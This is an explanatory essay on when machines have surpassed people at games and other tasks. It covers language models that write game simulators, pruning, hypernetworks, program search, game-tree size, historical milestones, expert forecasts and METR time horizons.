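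The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, reports that people can solve every game. At the test's release in March 2026, the best general model scored 0.50%. In September, the foundation reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the Standard harness, the software that connects all models to the games in the same way.

*ARC-AGI-3* (2026) calculates these scores by comparing the number of actions a player needs on each level, both to explore and to carry out the solution, with a human baseline. A model that finishes every level but wastes many actions scores well below 100%, so Astra's score doesn't mean that it failed 37.3% of the games. The human success rate of 100% is on a different scale from these scores.

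The rise is good evidence that, within six months, general models became much better at learning unfamiliar games. It is weaker evidence for the value of broad training, because the models also differed in other ways, and practice on similar puzzles may have helped. The software around the model also affects the score. On the same day, Astra scored 99.9% with a different harness that used OpenAI's own tools for managing the model's context.

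No specialist took part, so the results can't show how a general model compares with a program that has practised one of these games millions of times. Such a program would probably need fewer actions, but it would no longer be new to the game, and its practice would help it little in the next one.

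## General systems that build narrow ones

A general system can write or train a program to play just one new game, instead of playing it with its own general abilities. Torres Montoya argued that a general system can beat a narrow one only by creating a better narrow one. If that works, the general system needs time and computation to build the specialist, but its generality doesn't cause a lasting loss of skill.

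Suppose a language model takes 60 seconds to choose a move, and in an hour it could build a program that chooses equally good moves in one second. The program saves 59 seconds per move, so building it saves time if it makes at least 62 moves. If the program also plays better, it may be worth building for a single game.

### Writing a simulator from the rules

A language model that plays a board game directly has no exact simulator to search with. Lehrach, Hennes and colleagues (2025), in *Code World Models for General Game Playing*, had a language model write the missing simulator. Their agent, built at Google DeepMind, works as follows:

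1. It plays five games with random moves and records every position, legal move and reward.
2. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro reads the rules in ordinary language, together with the five records. It writes Python functions that list the legal moves, compute the next position, detect the end of the game and give the result.
3. A test program compares the functions' outputs with the records. If a test fails, Gemini receives the error message and revises the code, until every test passes or it has used up 500 attempts.
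4. During a match, Monte Carlo tree search, the method AlphaZero uses, runs 1,000 simulations on the written program before each move. There is no trained network, so the search usually judges a new position by playing ten random games from it.

In Connect Four, players drop discs into seven columns and try to get four in a row. Simplified versions of two of the functions might look like this:

```python
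def legal_actions(state):
    # a column is open if its top cell is empty
    return [c for c in range(7) if state["board"][5][c] == 0]

def apply_action(state, column):
    board = [row[:] for row in state["board"]]
    # the disc falls to the lowest empty cell
    row = min(r for r in range(6) if board[r][column] == 0)
    board[row][column] = state["player"]
    return {"board": board, "player": 3 - state["player"]}
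```

Row 0 is the bottom row, and the players are numbered 1 and 2. If the model had written `max` instead of `min`, discs would land in the top row, and the first recorded move would fail its test. But if the code that detects a win ignored one of the two diagonal directions, and none of the five recorded games ended with a win in that direction, every test would still pass.

Lehrach and colleagues tested the agent against Gemini choosing its moves directly and against the same search running on the true rules. The table combines 100 games in which the agent moved first and 100 in which it moved second. In the last column, a win counts as 1 and a draw as ½.

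| Game | Wins–draws–losses against Gemini | Wins because Gemini forfeited | Average score against search on the true rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connect Four | 200–0–0 | 3 | 0.49 |
| Tic-tac-toe | 5–195–0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Tic-tac-toe on a 6×6 board | 182–1–17 | 0 | 0.63 |
| A small chess variant | 200–0–0 | 189 | 0.52 |
| Backgammon | 200–0–0 | 200 | 0.08 |

Players forfeited if they failed to make a legal move, and they weren't given a list of legal moves. The wins at backgammon and the chess variant therefore mostly show that Gemini couldn't produce legal moves. Connect Four is better evidence that searching with a written simulator produces stronger play. On the 6×6 board, the agent probably beat search using the true rules because it also had a function that Gemini wrote to judge positions.

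In backgammon, the written program reproduced 99.93% of the moves in a separate test, but the agent lost more than 90% of its games against search on the true rules. The paper nevertheless describes the agent and its opponent as evenly matched in every game.

None of the opponents was a person or a leading game program, so these results aren't evidence of superhuman skill. The first player can always win Connect Four with perfect play, but search on the true rules lost 28 of the 100 games in which it moved first.

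### Games with hidden cards

In a card game, the search must also account for the cards the opponent may hold. Gemini therefore writes another function that takes what a player has seen and returns a complete game history that fits it, including the hidden cards. For example, if a player has the king in a three-card version of poker, the function should sometimes give the opponent the queen and sometimes the jack. Each simulation starts from one such guess, and the search combines its statistics for situations the player can't tell apart.

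The system tests the function by replaying each guessed history in the simulator and checking that it produces what the player actually saw. This shows that a guess is possible, but not that the function makes each guess with the right frequency.

Lehrach and colleagues tried an easier version, in which the practice records included the hidden cards, and a harder one, in which the records contained only what one player could see. They invented the games Quadranto and Hand of War, so Gemini couldn't have known them from its training.

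| Game | Measure | Hidden cards in the records | No hidden cards in the records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quadranto | agent's wins and losses against Gemini | 166 and 26 | 140 and 48 |
| Hand of War | agent's wins and losses against Gemini | 68 and 118 | 95 and 67 |
| Bargaining | average payoff, agent and Gemini | 8.85 and 4.02 | 7.05 and 6.47 |
| Leduc poker | agent's average gain | 0.76 | 0.53 |
| Gin rummy | agent's average gain | 121.77 | −17.22 |

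According to the paper, the agent matched or beat Gemini in nine of the ten games, but several of those results are weak evidence of skill. Gemini forfeited at least 99% of the gin rummy games in the easier version. After 500 attempts, the program written for gin rummy still failed about a quarter of its tests, and the agent did slightly worse than a player making random moves. The agent also lost to the random player in Hand of War. The most convincing evidence that the agent plays better than Gemini comes from Connect Four, the larger tic-tac-toe, Quadranto and bargaining.

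### A simulator can pass its tests and still play badly

Aguilar Martín (2026) repeated the Connect Four experiment with OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini in *When a Verified World Model Still Loses*. Search on the simulator that the model wrote beat the same model playing directly by 29 games to 1. The first draft of the simulator passed every test, probably because the model already knew the rules. Language-model calls for all the experiments in the paper cost about $2.

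The rest of the paper examines whether passing the tests is enough. It uses the small chess variant from the DeepMind experiments, in which a player wins by capturing the enemy general. Aguilar Martín added a tie-break rule that if both generals are still on the board after 100 moves, the player with more pieces wins. This rule decided about half of the games between players using tree search, but only 2.5% of games between random players, who usually lose a general early or finish with equal numbers of pieces.

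If a simulator lacks the tie-break, tests on random games may never reveal the omission. When a rule matters in a share $r$ of random games, the chance that $N$ games all miss it is $(1-r)^N$. The expected harm is then

$$\text{harm} = \text{cost of not knowing the rule} \times (1-r)^N$$

With $r$ = 0.025, the chance of missing the rule is 88% for five test games, 36% for 40 and below 1% for 200.

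To measure how much omitting the tie-break rule weakened play, Aguilar Martín compared two programs that used the same search, one with the rule in its simulator and one without it. Against an opponent that accounted for the rule, the program with it scored 0.495 points per game and the program without it scored 0.404, over 2,400 games each. The faulty simulator was right about more than 98% of the positions its search examined, but the few errors affected who won.

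He then had GPT-5.4-mini write simulators from rules that left out the tie-break. Nine of the 20 simulators passed the tests, and for all nine, the tie-break had never mattered in the sample games. Agents using these nine scored only 0.345. When the written rules were complete, all 20 simulators passed and the score was 0.471, close to even. So the problem arises mainly when the written rules are incomplete.

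More sample games did not make up for an incomplete description of the rules. The models did not work out the missing tie-break rule even from examples chosen to show it. Without any written rules, all five attempts at the basic chess variant failed the tests. Aguilar Martín concludes that the models translate rules into code and do not infer them from play.

Choosing better test games can help catch errors. In Beacon, a hidden-information game designed for this purpose, a faulty guessing function passed 8,156 checks on random games but lost every match. Replacing one of the 2,000 random games with one played by a competent player caught the error. However, this requires a competent player who already has access to the true game.

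### Training small models to write simulators

The DeepMind agent relied on a large model and many attempts. Serapio, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *Distilling Game Code World Model Generation into Lightweight Large Language Models*, trained Qwen2.5-3B, a model with only 3 billion parameters, to write a simulator in one attempt. The model first learned from correct programs for 23 games. It then practised by reinforcement learning, with automatic checks supplying the reward. The researchers tested it on seven other games:

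| Share of checks passed | Before training | After training | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code has the required form | 77.5% | 86.3% | 98.4% |
| Program behaves consistently in random games | 70.2% | 75.1% | 84.6% |
| Program follows the rules in sample scenarios | 8.5% | 14.4% | 33.8% |
| Program handles hidden information | 3.3% | 5.3% | 14.0% |
| Overall | 47.3% | 53.2% | 66.7% |

The overall score rewards code that runs, even if it implements the wrong game. A simulator that gets most of the scenarios wrong would be of little use for search, and Serapio and colleagues did not test how well an agent plays with these programs. A larger language model wrote the scenarios, so some of the expected answers may be wrong. The small model sometimes wrote a comment saying that the function for guessing hidden cards was too difficult, then substituted a simpler one that didn't work.

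*AutoHarness* (2026) has a language model write a program that is smaller than a full simulator and works alongside the model. The paper argues that writing a complete simulator is unnecessary work for complex games in which a fairly simple strategy is enough.

### Cutting a specialist out of a general network

When a general network already has the skill, a developer can try to extract it. One way is to prune the network by removing the neurons (its simple units) that contribute least to the task, then training the rest a little more. Another is distillation, in which a small network learns to reproduce a large network's output probabilities. If the large network gives a handwritten digit a 90% chance of being a 4 and an 8% chance of being a 6, the small one learns something about how similar the two digits look, which it couldn't learn from the label "4" alone.

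Michaud and colleagues compared pruning and distillation with training a small network from scratch. They started from a network with 2,400 hidden neurons and required 97% accuracy at recognising even digits. Pruning reached this target with fewer examples and fewer neurons than the other two methods. Only pruning could consistently reach it with fewer than 25 hidden neurons.

They found the same order for predicting Python code. They pruned Llama-3.2-1B, a language model with about a billion parameters, and retrained the remaining network on Python. For a given size and amount of new data, the pruned network predicted better than one trained from scratch or one that learned from the larger Llama-3.1-8B.

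This comparison leaves out the training of the general model. The pruned network inherited its parameters from that model, while the other two started from random values. The result is therefore useful mainly to someone who already has a general model. Michaud and colleagues also call it tentative, because they didn't adjust the training settings for each network.

Removing the unwanted skills is harder because networks often spread each skill over many neurons. Suppose a network represents chess by a number $c$ and translation by a number $t$, and stores them in two neurons with outputs $c+t$ and $c-t$. Later layers can recover $c$ as half the sum of the two outputs and $t$ as half their difference. If a developer deletes the second neuron, only $c+t$ remains, so the translation signal is still partly there and is now mixed into the chess signal.

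In the small parity networks from their curriculum experiment, Michaud and colleagues tried to keep one composite task and remove another. After heavy pruning, a little retraining often restored some of the unwanted skill. They had more success when they first trained on the wanted task with a penalty

$$R(\theta) = \sum_g \sqrt{\sum_{i \in g}\theta_i^2}$$

where each group $g$ contains all the parameters of one neuron. A neuron with parameters 3 and 4 adds 5 to the penalty. This pushes all the parameters of an unneeded neuron towards zero together, so the developer can remove it cleanly. After this treatment, they could no longer recover the unwanted task.

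When the researchers retrained the language model after pruning, removing neurons at random worked about as well as removing those that seemed least important for Python. This suggests that the model has no separate set of Python neurons, or at least none that their method could find. They tested the pruned language models only on Python, so it isn't clear how narrow these models became.

Pruning and distillation mainly reduce the compute needed to run an existing skill, so there is little reason to expect the resulting specialist to be better than the general model it came from.

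### Networks that produce other networks

A network can also output the parameters of a smaller one. A developer trains the larger network, called a hypernetwork, on many related tasks. The hypernetwork then reads a few examples of a new task and produces a specialist in a single pass, without further training. *Model of Models* (Howell, 2026) compared this approach with several alternatives, including fine-tuning a model on the examples and having a model reread them for each answer.

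In the simplest test, each task was a wave with its own height and horizontal shift, and the system received ten points on it. The specialist's average squared error was 0.005, compared with 0.171 for a method that adapts a network by training on the ten points. Both methods had previously trained on the same number of waves. In another test, the specialists, with 1,700 parameters, drew simple shapes about as accurately as a larger network and three times as fast.

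The approach tied with its strongest competitor at detecting liver disease from real blood test data after seeing 16 examples. The specialist had a 96.6% chance of ranking a random patient with the disease above a random healthy person, compared with 96.7% for TabPFN, a leading general model for tables of data. Unlike TabPFN, the specialist doesn't have to process the examples again for every new patient.

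The approach did much worse at predicting text. A specialist produced from 512 characters of a document improved only about 15% as much as a language model did from reading those characters directly. On ARC, a collection of visual puzzles, the approach solved none that had unfamiliar rules.

Howell proposes predicting success from how many examples it takes to achieve 90% of the total drop in the specialist's error. That number was 3 for the waves, which differ in only two ways, and 2 for the blood tests. For text and puzzles, the error never levelled off. The measure fits these results, but the paper covers only a handful of tasks, and a developer can take the measurement only after training the hypernetwork.

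The specialists can also fail without warning. When the waves rose and fell up to twice as fast as any in training, the error reached 8.2, about twice the error from always answering zero. These were small experiments by one researcher, with language models of at most 15 million parameters, so larger hypernetworks may do better.

### Searching for programs with a scorer

A developer who can't write down how to do a task may still be able to score attempts at it. AlphaEvolve, another Google DeepMind system, uses such a score to improve computer programs. According to *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026), the user provides instructions, a starting program and an evaluator that scores programs. Language models propose changes to programs from a database, and the system compiles and scores each new version. The best correct versions go back into the database.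 The system also keeps the stored programs varied so that the search doesn't narrow to one idea too early.

*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) describes a way of using AlphaEvolve in which each program it generates searches for solutions to one mathematical problem. The evaluator runs the program for a fixed time and scores the best solution it finds. The final program can only search for solutions to that problem.

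One of AlphaEvolve's test problems is to place 32 circles in a square so that they don't overlap and the sum of their radii is as large as possible. A computer can easily check a solution, as in the hexagon puzzle. *CodeEvolve* (2025) presents a similar open-source system, which beat AlphaEvolve's published result on this problem using Qwen3-Coder-30B, a freely available model. Simplified versions of the search did not beat AlphaEvolve, so the search procedure mattered as well as the language model.

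Writing a useful evaluator can be difficult. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) gives the example of a user who asks for a new lower bound on the kissing number in 24 dimensions, the most equal spheres that can touch a central one without overlapping. AlphaEvolve can't optimize a request in that form. The search would also need a graded score, since nearly every arrangement would fail a pass-or-fail test. Even a good score can't show whether an improvement exists. Mathematicians proved in 1979 that the kissing number in 24 dimensions is exactly 196,560, so no search could find a higher lower bound.

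### Where building a specialist remains expensive

Each of these methods needs something that a task may not provide. Shirt folding, for example, has no exact rules for a language model to translate, and a program search would be slow because a real robot would have to make each attempt. Pruning requires a general model that already folds shirts well, and a hypernetwork needs many similar tasks to train on.

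In chess, all these ingredients are available, but training a strong specialist still takes a lot of practice. A language model can write a simulator with little computing power, but the simulator provides only the rules. Lehrach and colleagues also trained small networks inside the written simulators for 10 million steps, against an opponent that moved at random. In Connect Four, the resulting network lost all 200 games to tree search on the same kind of simulator. Self-play would probably have produced a better player, but reaching AlphaZero's strength that way takes a great deal of computing power. A general system can avoid that training by running Stockfish, which other people have already developed. For a new game with no such program, it has to do the practice itself.

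## Whether task structure predicts when machines pass people

A language model can write an exact simulator for a new board game but not for folding shirts. If exact rules matter as much as they seem to, machines should have passed the best people first at tasks that have them. The table lists twelve tasks, roughly by date. "Full information" means the system can see everything relevant to its choice, and the last column gives an estimate of how many ways a game can go.

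| Task | Year machines passed the best people | System | Exact simulator | Full information | Automatic scoring | Game tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draughts | 1994 | narrow | yes | yes | yes | 10<sup>31</sup> |
| Othello | 1997 | narrow | yes | yes | yes | 10<sup>58</sup> |
| Chess | 1997 or 2006 | narrow | yes | yes | yes | 10<sup>123</sup> |
| Scrabble | 1998 to 2006 | narrow | yes, with random tiles | no | yes | no standard figure |
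| Image classification | 2015 | narrow | no | not applicable | yes, against human labels | none |
| Go | 2016 or 2017 | narrow | yes | yes | yes | 10<sup>360</sup> |
| Shogi | 2017 | narrow | yes | yes | yes | 10<sup>226</sup> |
| Poker | 2017 (two players), 2019 (six) | narrow | yes, with random cards | no | yes | not comparable |
| StarCraft II | not shown; Grandmaster level in 2019 | narrow | yes | no | yes | no useful figure |
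| Protein structure | 2020 | narrow | no | not applicable | yes, against experiments | none |
| Drone racing | 2022 | narrow | no, a corrected approximation | no | yes | none |
| Programming contests | 2025 to 2026 | general | yes, programs can be run | yes, except for the tests | yes | none |

Many of these dates depend on what counts as passing people. *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts*, a study by the research group AI Impacts, reports that the program Chinook drew six games with the world champion, Marion Tinsley, in 1994. Tinsley then withdrew because he had cancer. The draws showed that Chinook was about as good as the best human player, but the match didn't show that it was better.

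IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov at chess in 1997, but their six-game match was too short to prove that it was the stronger player. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) dates the crossover to 2006 instead, when the program Rybka was rated 2902 and Kasparov, the top-rated person, 2851. Those ratings come from different pools of players, so a 51-point gap doesn't settle the date either.

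The Scrabble dates also come from short matches, in a game with a lot of luck. Maven beat Adam Logan, a former North American champion, in 1998, and Quackle beat David Boys, a former world champion, in 2006.

It is uncertain whether machines passed people at classifying images in 2015. That year, a network misclassified 4.5% of the pictures in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, when allowed five guesses per picture. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020) compares this with an error of 5.1% for the better of two trained people. But that person labelled only 1,500 images, so the human figure has a standard error of about 0.6 percentage points, as large as the network's lead. For proteins, AlphaFold competed with research teams using their own programs, because people don't work out a protein's shape by eye.

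Two columns of the table provide very little evidence. Every task has automatic scoring, but nobody could have dated the machine's victory without some agreed measure of performance. Eleven of the twelve systems were narrow, but for most of these years no general system was good enough to compete.

The simulator column varies, but it doesn't fit the simplest version of the claim. Machines matched people at classifying images, which has no exact simulator, before they won at Go, which has one. People also stayed ahead in Go for almost half a century after the first program appeared in 1968. Exact rules and a clear winner don't guarantee an early victory for machines, so something else has to explain why machines won at draughts more than 20 years before Go.

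### Game trees and the order of the board games

The size of the game tree is one possible predictor. If a typical position offers *b* moves and a typical game lasts *d* moves, counting each player's moves separately, the tree has about *b<sup>d</sup>* endpoints. For Othello, that is about 10<sup>58</sup>. These estimates are rough because small changes in *d* have large effects. The estimate of 10<sup>360</sup> for Go assumes 150 moves per game. With 211 moves, it would be about 10<sup>506</sup>.

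No chess program searches anything like 10<sup>123</sup> positions, so the tree's size can matter only indirectly. In the best case, alpha-beta search, the method that skips moves that can't affect the result, needs about *b*<sup>*k*/2</sup> positions to look *k* moves ahead. A program that examines *N* positions can therefore see

$$k = \frac{2\log N}{\log b}$$

moves into the future. The last column below uses *N* = 10<sup>10</sup>, which is about three minutes' work at 60 million positions a second.

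| Game | Moves per position | Moves per game | Game tree | Moves the program can look ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draughts | 2.8 | 70 | 10<sup>31</sup> | 45 |
| Othello | 10 | 58 | 10<sup>58</sup> | 20 |
| Chess | 35 | 80 | 10<sup>123</sup> | 13 |
| Shogi | 92 | 115 | 10<sup>226</sup> | 10 |
| Go | 250 | 150 | 10<sup>360</sup> | 8 |

The same computer can search most of a game of draughts but only a small part of a game of Go. But among these five games, those with more moves per position also have larger game trees, so we can't use the dates when machines passed people to tell which of the two matters.

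Machines beat top human players in an order that only roughly matches the sizes of the games. Deep Blue beat Kasparov in May 1997, three months before Logistello beat the Othello champion six games to none. AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the best Go players, in 2016, but the holder of shogi's Meijin title didn't lose to the program Ponanza until 2017. If we date the machines' wins by these matches, two of the ten pairs of games are in the wrong order. A random order of five games would match the sizes at least this well about 12% of the time.

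The fit is perfect if chess is dated to 2006 and Go to AlphaGo's win over the top-ranked player, Ke Jie, in May 2017, days after Ponanza's match. A perfect fit would happen by luck once in 120 times. Match dates also depend on when a champion agrees to play. Othello programs, for example, were probably ahead of people for some time before 1997.

A forecast is better evidence than a pattern found afterwards. *Two-Player Perfect Information Games* (Hsu, 2024) reproduces predictions that Allis and colleagues made in 1990 about the year 2000. They expected programs to be clearly better than the best person at draughts, level with the world champion at chess, and still at amateur level in Go on a full-sized board. All three predictions were about right. But Allis and colleagues knew how well programs played in 1990, so they could have made these predictions by extending existing trends, without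 considering game-tree size.

Game-tree size is a poor guide to when machines caught up with people in backgammon. The game has full information, but its tree, at about 10<sup>144</sup>, is larger than that of chess, mainly because of the dice. Even so, the program TD-Gammon was playing about as well as the best people by the mid-1990s. It had learned through self-play to judge positions well, so it hardly needed to look ahead.

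Judging positions was also the main obstacle in Go. In chess, counting the pieces gives a useful first estimate of who is ahead, but Go has no equivalent. Programs improved quickly once researchers replaced hand-written judgements with statistics from large numbers of simulated games. Hsu reports that the program Zen beat a top professional in 2012 with a four-stone handicap. Four years later AlphaGo, which added neural networks, won without a handicap. The board and rules hadn't changed, so the size of the game tree can't explain the improvement.

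Research on solving games suggests the same. Solving a game means working out the result when both sides play perfectly, which is harder than beating people. Draughts programs matched the champion in 1994, but researchers didn't solve the game until 2007. Heule and Rothkrantz found in *Solving games* that neither the number of positions nor the size of the game tree explains the order in which researchers solved eight games. Researchers solved qubic, a three-dimensional version of noughts and crosses, in 1980, more than 20 years before awari, a smaller game in which players move seeds between pits.

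Qubic's board has 192 symmetries, which reduce the 249,984 possible ways to play the first three moves to seven. The proof for qubic had to store the right move for only 2,929 positions, while the one for awari covered 889 billion. Heule and Rothkrantz conclude that whether a game can be solved depends on whether known methods can exploit its structure. The same is probably true of beating people. However, this criterion is a much less useful predictor than tree size, because researchers often learn which methods work only by solving the game.

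### Hidden information and real time

Hidden cards can delay machines even when a game is small. Two-player limit poker, in which the rules fix the size of each bet, has about 10<sup>17</sup> possible states, fewer than the 10<sup>21</sup> positions of draughts. But it took until 2008, 14 years after Chinook's match with Tinsley, for a program called Polaris to narrowly beat a team of professionals. Programs didn't beat professionals at no-limit poker, which is far larger, until 2017. Size still seems to matter among poker games, but a poker game is much harder for a program than a board game of similar size, because the value of a poker position can't be worked out from that position alone.

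Hidden information doesn't always have this effect. In Scrabble, players can't see each other's tiles, but they gain much more from finding good words than from guessing the opponent's rack. A program with a complete dictionary finds every legal play at once, while even champions miss some. How much difficulty hidden information adds therefore depends on how much good play relies on guessing what the opponent has and concealing one's own position.

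StarCraft II adds real-time play, so neither player waits for the other to move. The two players gather resources, build armies and fight, each seeing only the parts of the map near their own units. A player can choose among roughly 10<sup>26</sup> actions at each step, and a game lasts thousands of steps, so a tree just 1,000 steps deep would have 10<sup>26,000</sup> endpoints. But most of those actions are practically the same, such as sending a soldier to one point or to another right beside it, so when machines beat the best Go players, StarCraft II was not as far out of reach as its tree size alone would suggest.

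DeepMind's AlphaStar began by imitating recordings of human games, because an agent that starts with random actions is very unlikely to discover a workable strategy. It then improved by playing against a league of other agents. Some of those agents trained only to find weaknesses in the main agents, which made AlphaStar less likely to develop habits that opponents could exploit. Unlike AlphaZero, AlphaStar chose its actions directly from its network's output, without searching ahead.

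In December 2018, AlphaStar beat Grzegorz Komincz, a professional who plays as MaNa, five games to none. Komincz seems to have finished 13th in that year's main professional circuit (Korzekwa 2020, *Time for AI to cross the human range in StarCraft*). AlphaStar could see all the visible parts of the map at once and give very fast commands in short bursts. When DeepMind tested a version that had to move its view around the map as people do, Komincz won.

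A later version of AlphaStar had this limited view and stricter limits on its speed. In 2019 it played anonymously on the game's public server and reached Grandmaster, the top league, with each of the game's three armies. It was rated above 99.8% of ranked players, but the best professionals were rated higher. AlphaStar therefore didn't show superhuman performance, even though StarCraft II has an exact simulator and automatic scoring.

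### Why some tasks took decades and others a few years

AI Impacts also measured how long machines took to get from a human beginner's level to the top. The last column below instead starts from the first known program for the task.

| Task | Beginner to top human level | First program to top human level |
|---|---|---|
| Draughts | about 38 years (1956–1994) | 43 years |
| Chess | about 49 years (1957–2006) | 49 years |
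| Go | over 30 years (before 1987–2017) | 49 years |
| StarCraft | about 21 years (1998–2018) | about 21 years |
| ImageNet classification | 3 years (2012–2015) | at least 17 years |

Much of the difference between 49 years for chess and three for images comes from when the count starts. The first complete chess program already played like a beginner, with a rating of about 800. Image classifiers took at least 14 years to reach the level of an untrained person, so most of the difficult work was done before the three years began.

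The human range is also much wider in chess. A beginner rated 800 should score about seven points in a million games against Kasparov at 2851. Millions of people play chess, and the best start as children and practise for decades, whereas hardly anybody practises sorting photographs into ImageNet's 1,000 categories. AI Impacts asked five untrained people to take the test, and their median accuracy was 81%, compared with 94.9% for the trained annotator. If people competed at it for a living, the best would probably score higher, and machines would have needed longer to catch up.

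Years of progress are also hard to compare across periods, because chess programs started on the computers of the 1950s, while image classifiers crossed the human range on graphics chips that could train large networks. The StarCraft figure has another problem, because it starts with the original 1998 game, but AlphaStar played the sequel. Korzekwa describes AlphaStar's level as high professional, but his table labels the end of the span "superhuman".

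The end date for Go depends on an indirect argument. Grace (2020), in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*, notes that a new version of AlphaGo won 89 of 100 games against the version that had beaten Ke Jie. She argues that if the older version could win more than 11% of its games against him, the newer one should win more than half. This assumes that playing strength forms a single scale, which is sometimes false, since amateurs could beat the program that beat KataGo. But nobody had designed the new AlphaGo specifically to exploit the old one, so the argument is reasonable here.

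### Moravec's paradox and the criteria of 2017

In *Mind Children* (1988), the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that computers could easily match adults at draughts or intelligence tests but could hardly match a one-year-old at seeing and moving. He attributed this pattern, now known as Moravec's paradox, to evolution. Animals have been under pressure to see and move well for hundreds of millions of years, while abstract reasoning is recent. People find walking easier than chess because their brains have highly developed machinery for walking but not for chess.

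Moravec's explanation and the one based on task structure often make the same prediction. Chess is a recent human activity with exact rules, whereas handling cloth uses ancient skills and is hard to simulate. Image classification helps to separate the two explanations. Seeing is one of the oldest skills, but machines caught up with people on ImageNet two years before the StarCraft forecasts below were published, and well before machines could play that game at a professional level. The image classifiers had over a million labelled photographs to learn from and an automatic score. A robot's record-beating half-marathon in 2026 is similar, since running is ancient but a clock can score it. The age of the skill didn't prevent rapid progress where developers found good data or a good simulator.

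Erik Brynjolfsson, an economist, and Tom Mitchell, a computer scientist, tried to describe suitable tasks more directly in *What can machine learning do?* (2017). They listed eight conditions that make a task suitable for machine learning:

- It maps well-defined inputs to well-defined outputs.
- Large digital data sets of such pairs exist, or somebody can create them.
- It gives clear feedback, with definable goals and measures.
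- It needs no long chains of reasoning that depend on varied background knowledge or common sense.
- Nobody needs a detailed explanation of the decision.
- Users can tolerate errors.
- What the system has to learn doesn't change quickly.
- It needs no special dexterity, physical skill or mobility.

The conditions on data and feedback have held up well and fit nearly every row of the first table. The condition on reasoning now predicts poorly, because general models solve contest and research-level mathematics problems that require long chains of reasoning and much background knowledge. Computers can often check the answers to these problems, so clear feedback seems to have mattered more than the length of the reasoning. Physical skill remains an obstacle, but Swift and Ace overcame it in settings that their developers could measure closely.

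The list was a guide only to the methods of 2017. It also doesn't weight its conditions. A task that meets five of them might be easier or harder than one that meets a different five, so the list can't rank tasks without further assumptions.

### What experts forecast in 2016

Researchers' forecasts show whether experts could predict the order in which machines would pass people. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports a 2016 survey of 352 machine learning researchers about 32 milestones, with between 24 and 52 of them answering each question. The table gives the year by which the combined forecast put the chance of reaching each milestone at 50%.

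| Milestone | Forecast | What had happened by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Win the World Series of Poker | 2020 | Pluribus beat top professionals in 2019, though not in that tournament |
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a typical shop employee | 2022 | not shown |
| Beat the best StarCraft II players at least half the time | 2022 | not shown |
| Beat professional testers at all Atari games | 2025 | DeepMind's Agent57 passed the standard human scores on 57 games in 2020 |
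| Write a high-school history essay that gets high marks | 2026 | language models could do this by about 2023 |
| Beat the fastest runners over 5 kilometres on two legs | 2028 | nearly: a robot beat the human half-marathon record in 2026 |
| Match the best entrants in the Putnam, a university mathematics contest | 2050 | very probably reached |
| Routinely prove new theorems fit for top mathematics journals | 2059 | possibly close, with many AI-written papers still to be checked |

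The half-marathon doesn't quite settle whether the running milestone has been met, because people run faster over 5 kilometres. The judgement on the Putnam is an inference from the gold-medal scores of 2025 and the research-level problems that models have solved since.

A median forecast should come too early about half the time, so a single miss is not necessarily a mistake, and the order of the forecasts is more informative. The researchers expected machines to fold laundry 28 years before matching the best Putnam entrants, but the mathematics came first. Task structure would have predicted the right order, because a computer can run and check many attempts at a mathematics problem in the time a robot takes to fold one shirt. This was harder to see in 2016, when computers could check formal proofs but had no good way of producing them.

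Success on the essay is harder to explain by automatic scoring, because no program could reliably grade a history essay. Language models learned to write good ones by imitating a huge amount of human text, which can bring a system to the level of a good student without a scorer. Imitation may not be enough to surpass the best human writers, and the survey's forecast for a bestselling novel was 2049.

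Researchers have since revised these forecasts. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) compares surveys from 2022 and 2023. In that one year, the expected dates moved earlier for 21 of 32 milestones and later for 11, with an average shift of one year earlier. The date for publishable theorems moved earlier, to about 2045. Researchers expected machines to fold laundry within ten years, but thought that machines able to install the wiring in a new house were 17 years away.

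### Whether the same features order general models

The dates so far mostly concern specialist systems. Checking whether the same features affect general models is easier with one measure that covers many kinds of task. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, uses the 50% time horizon. This is the length of task that a model has a 50% chance of completing, where length is the time the task takes skilled people. It shows where models are further along, though it doesn't measure superhuman skill.

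METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) estimated horizons from nine existing benchmarks. If a task takes people *t* minutes and the model's horizon is *h*, METR assumes that the chance of success is

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta(\log_2 h - \log_2 t)}}$$

where *β* sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Its average on METR's own software tasks was about 0.6. A model with a horizon of 100 minutes would then succeed on 77% of 25-minute tasks and 23% of 400-minute tasks. For multiple-choice tests, METR also allowed for lucky guesses.

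In software, mathematics contests and science questions, horizons ranged from 50 minutes to 200 or more and doubled every two to six months. When models operated a computer through its screen or a web browser, horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter but grew at a similar rate. The horizon of Tesla's self-driving software doubled about every 20 months, compared with three months for one mathematics contest. If both rates lasted three years, the mathematics horizon would grow about 4,000-fold and the driving one about 3.5-fold.

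Task structure predicts the slow progress in driving. A car has to act in real time with incomplete information about its surroundings, and it has to be tested in real traffic to confirm that it drives safely. But the evidence on driving comes from one company's product, and METR had to use a different method to measure it.

Exact practice and scoring were not enough to make models nearly as good at using computers as at programming. A virtual computer is an exact environment that a developer can reset at will, and an automatic test can usually determine whether the task succeeded. METR cites a finding that 75% of failures on one benchmark, OSWorld, involved inaccurate mouse clicks, but that doesn't explain the low scores on web tasks where models received the page's underlying structure. Part of the reason may be that models had seen far more text and code than recordings of people using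 computers.

The gap has since narrowed. Epoch AI's *Where is my ten minute AGI* put the best AI score on OSWorld at a little over 40%, compared with about 73% for people, who took a median of 112 seconds per task. In March 2026, OpenAI reported 75% for GPT-5.4 on a corrected version of the benchmark. That isn't superhuman, because the human figure isn't the score of the best computer users. The result does suggest that computer use was about two years behind programming rather than permanently harder.

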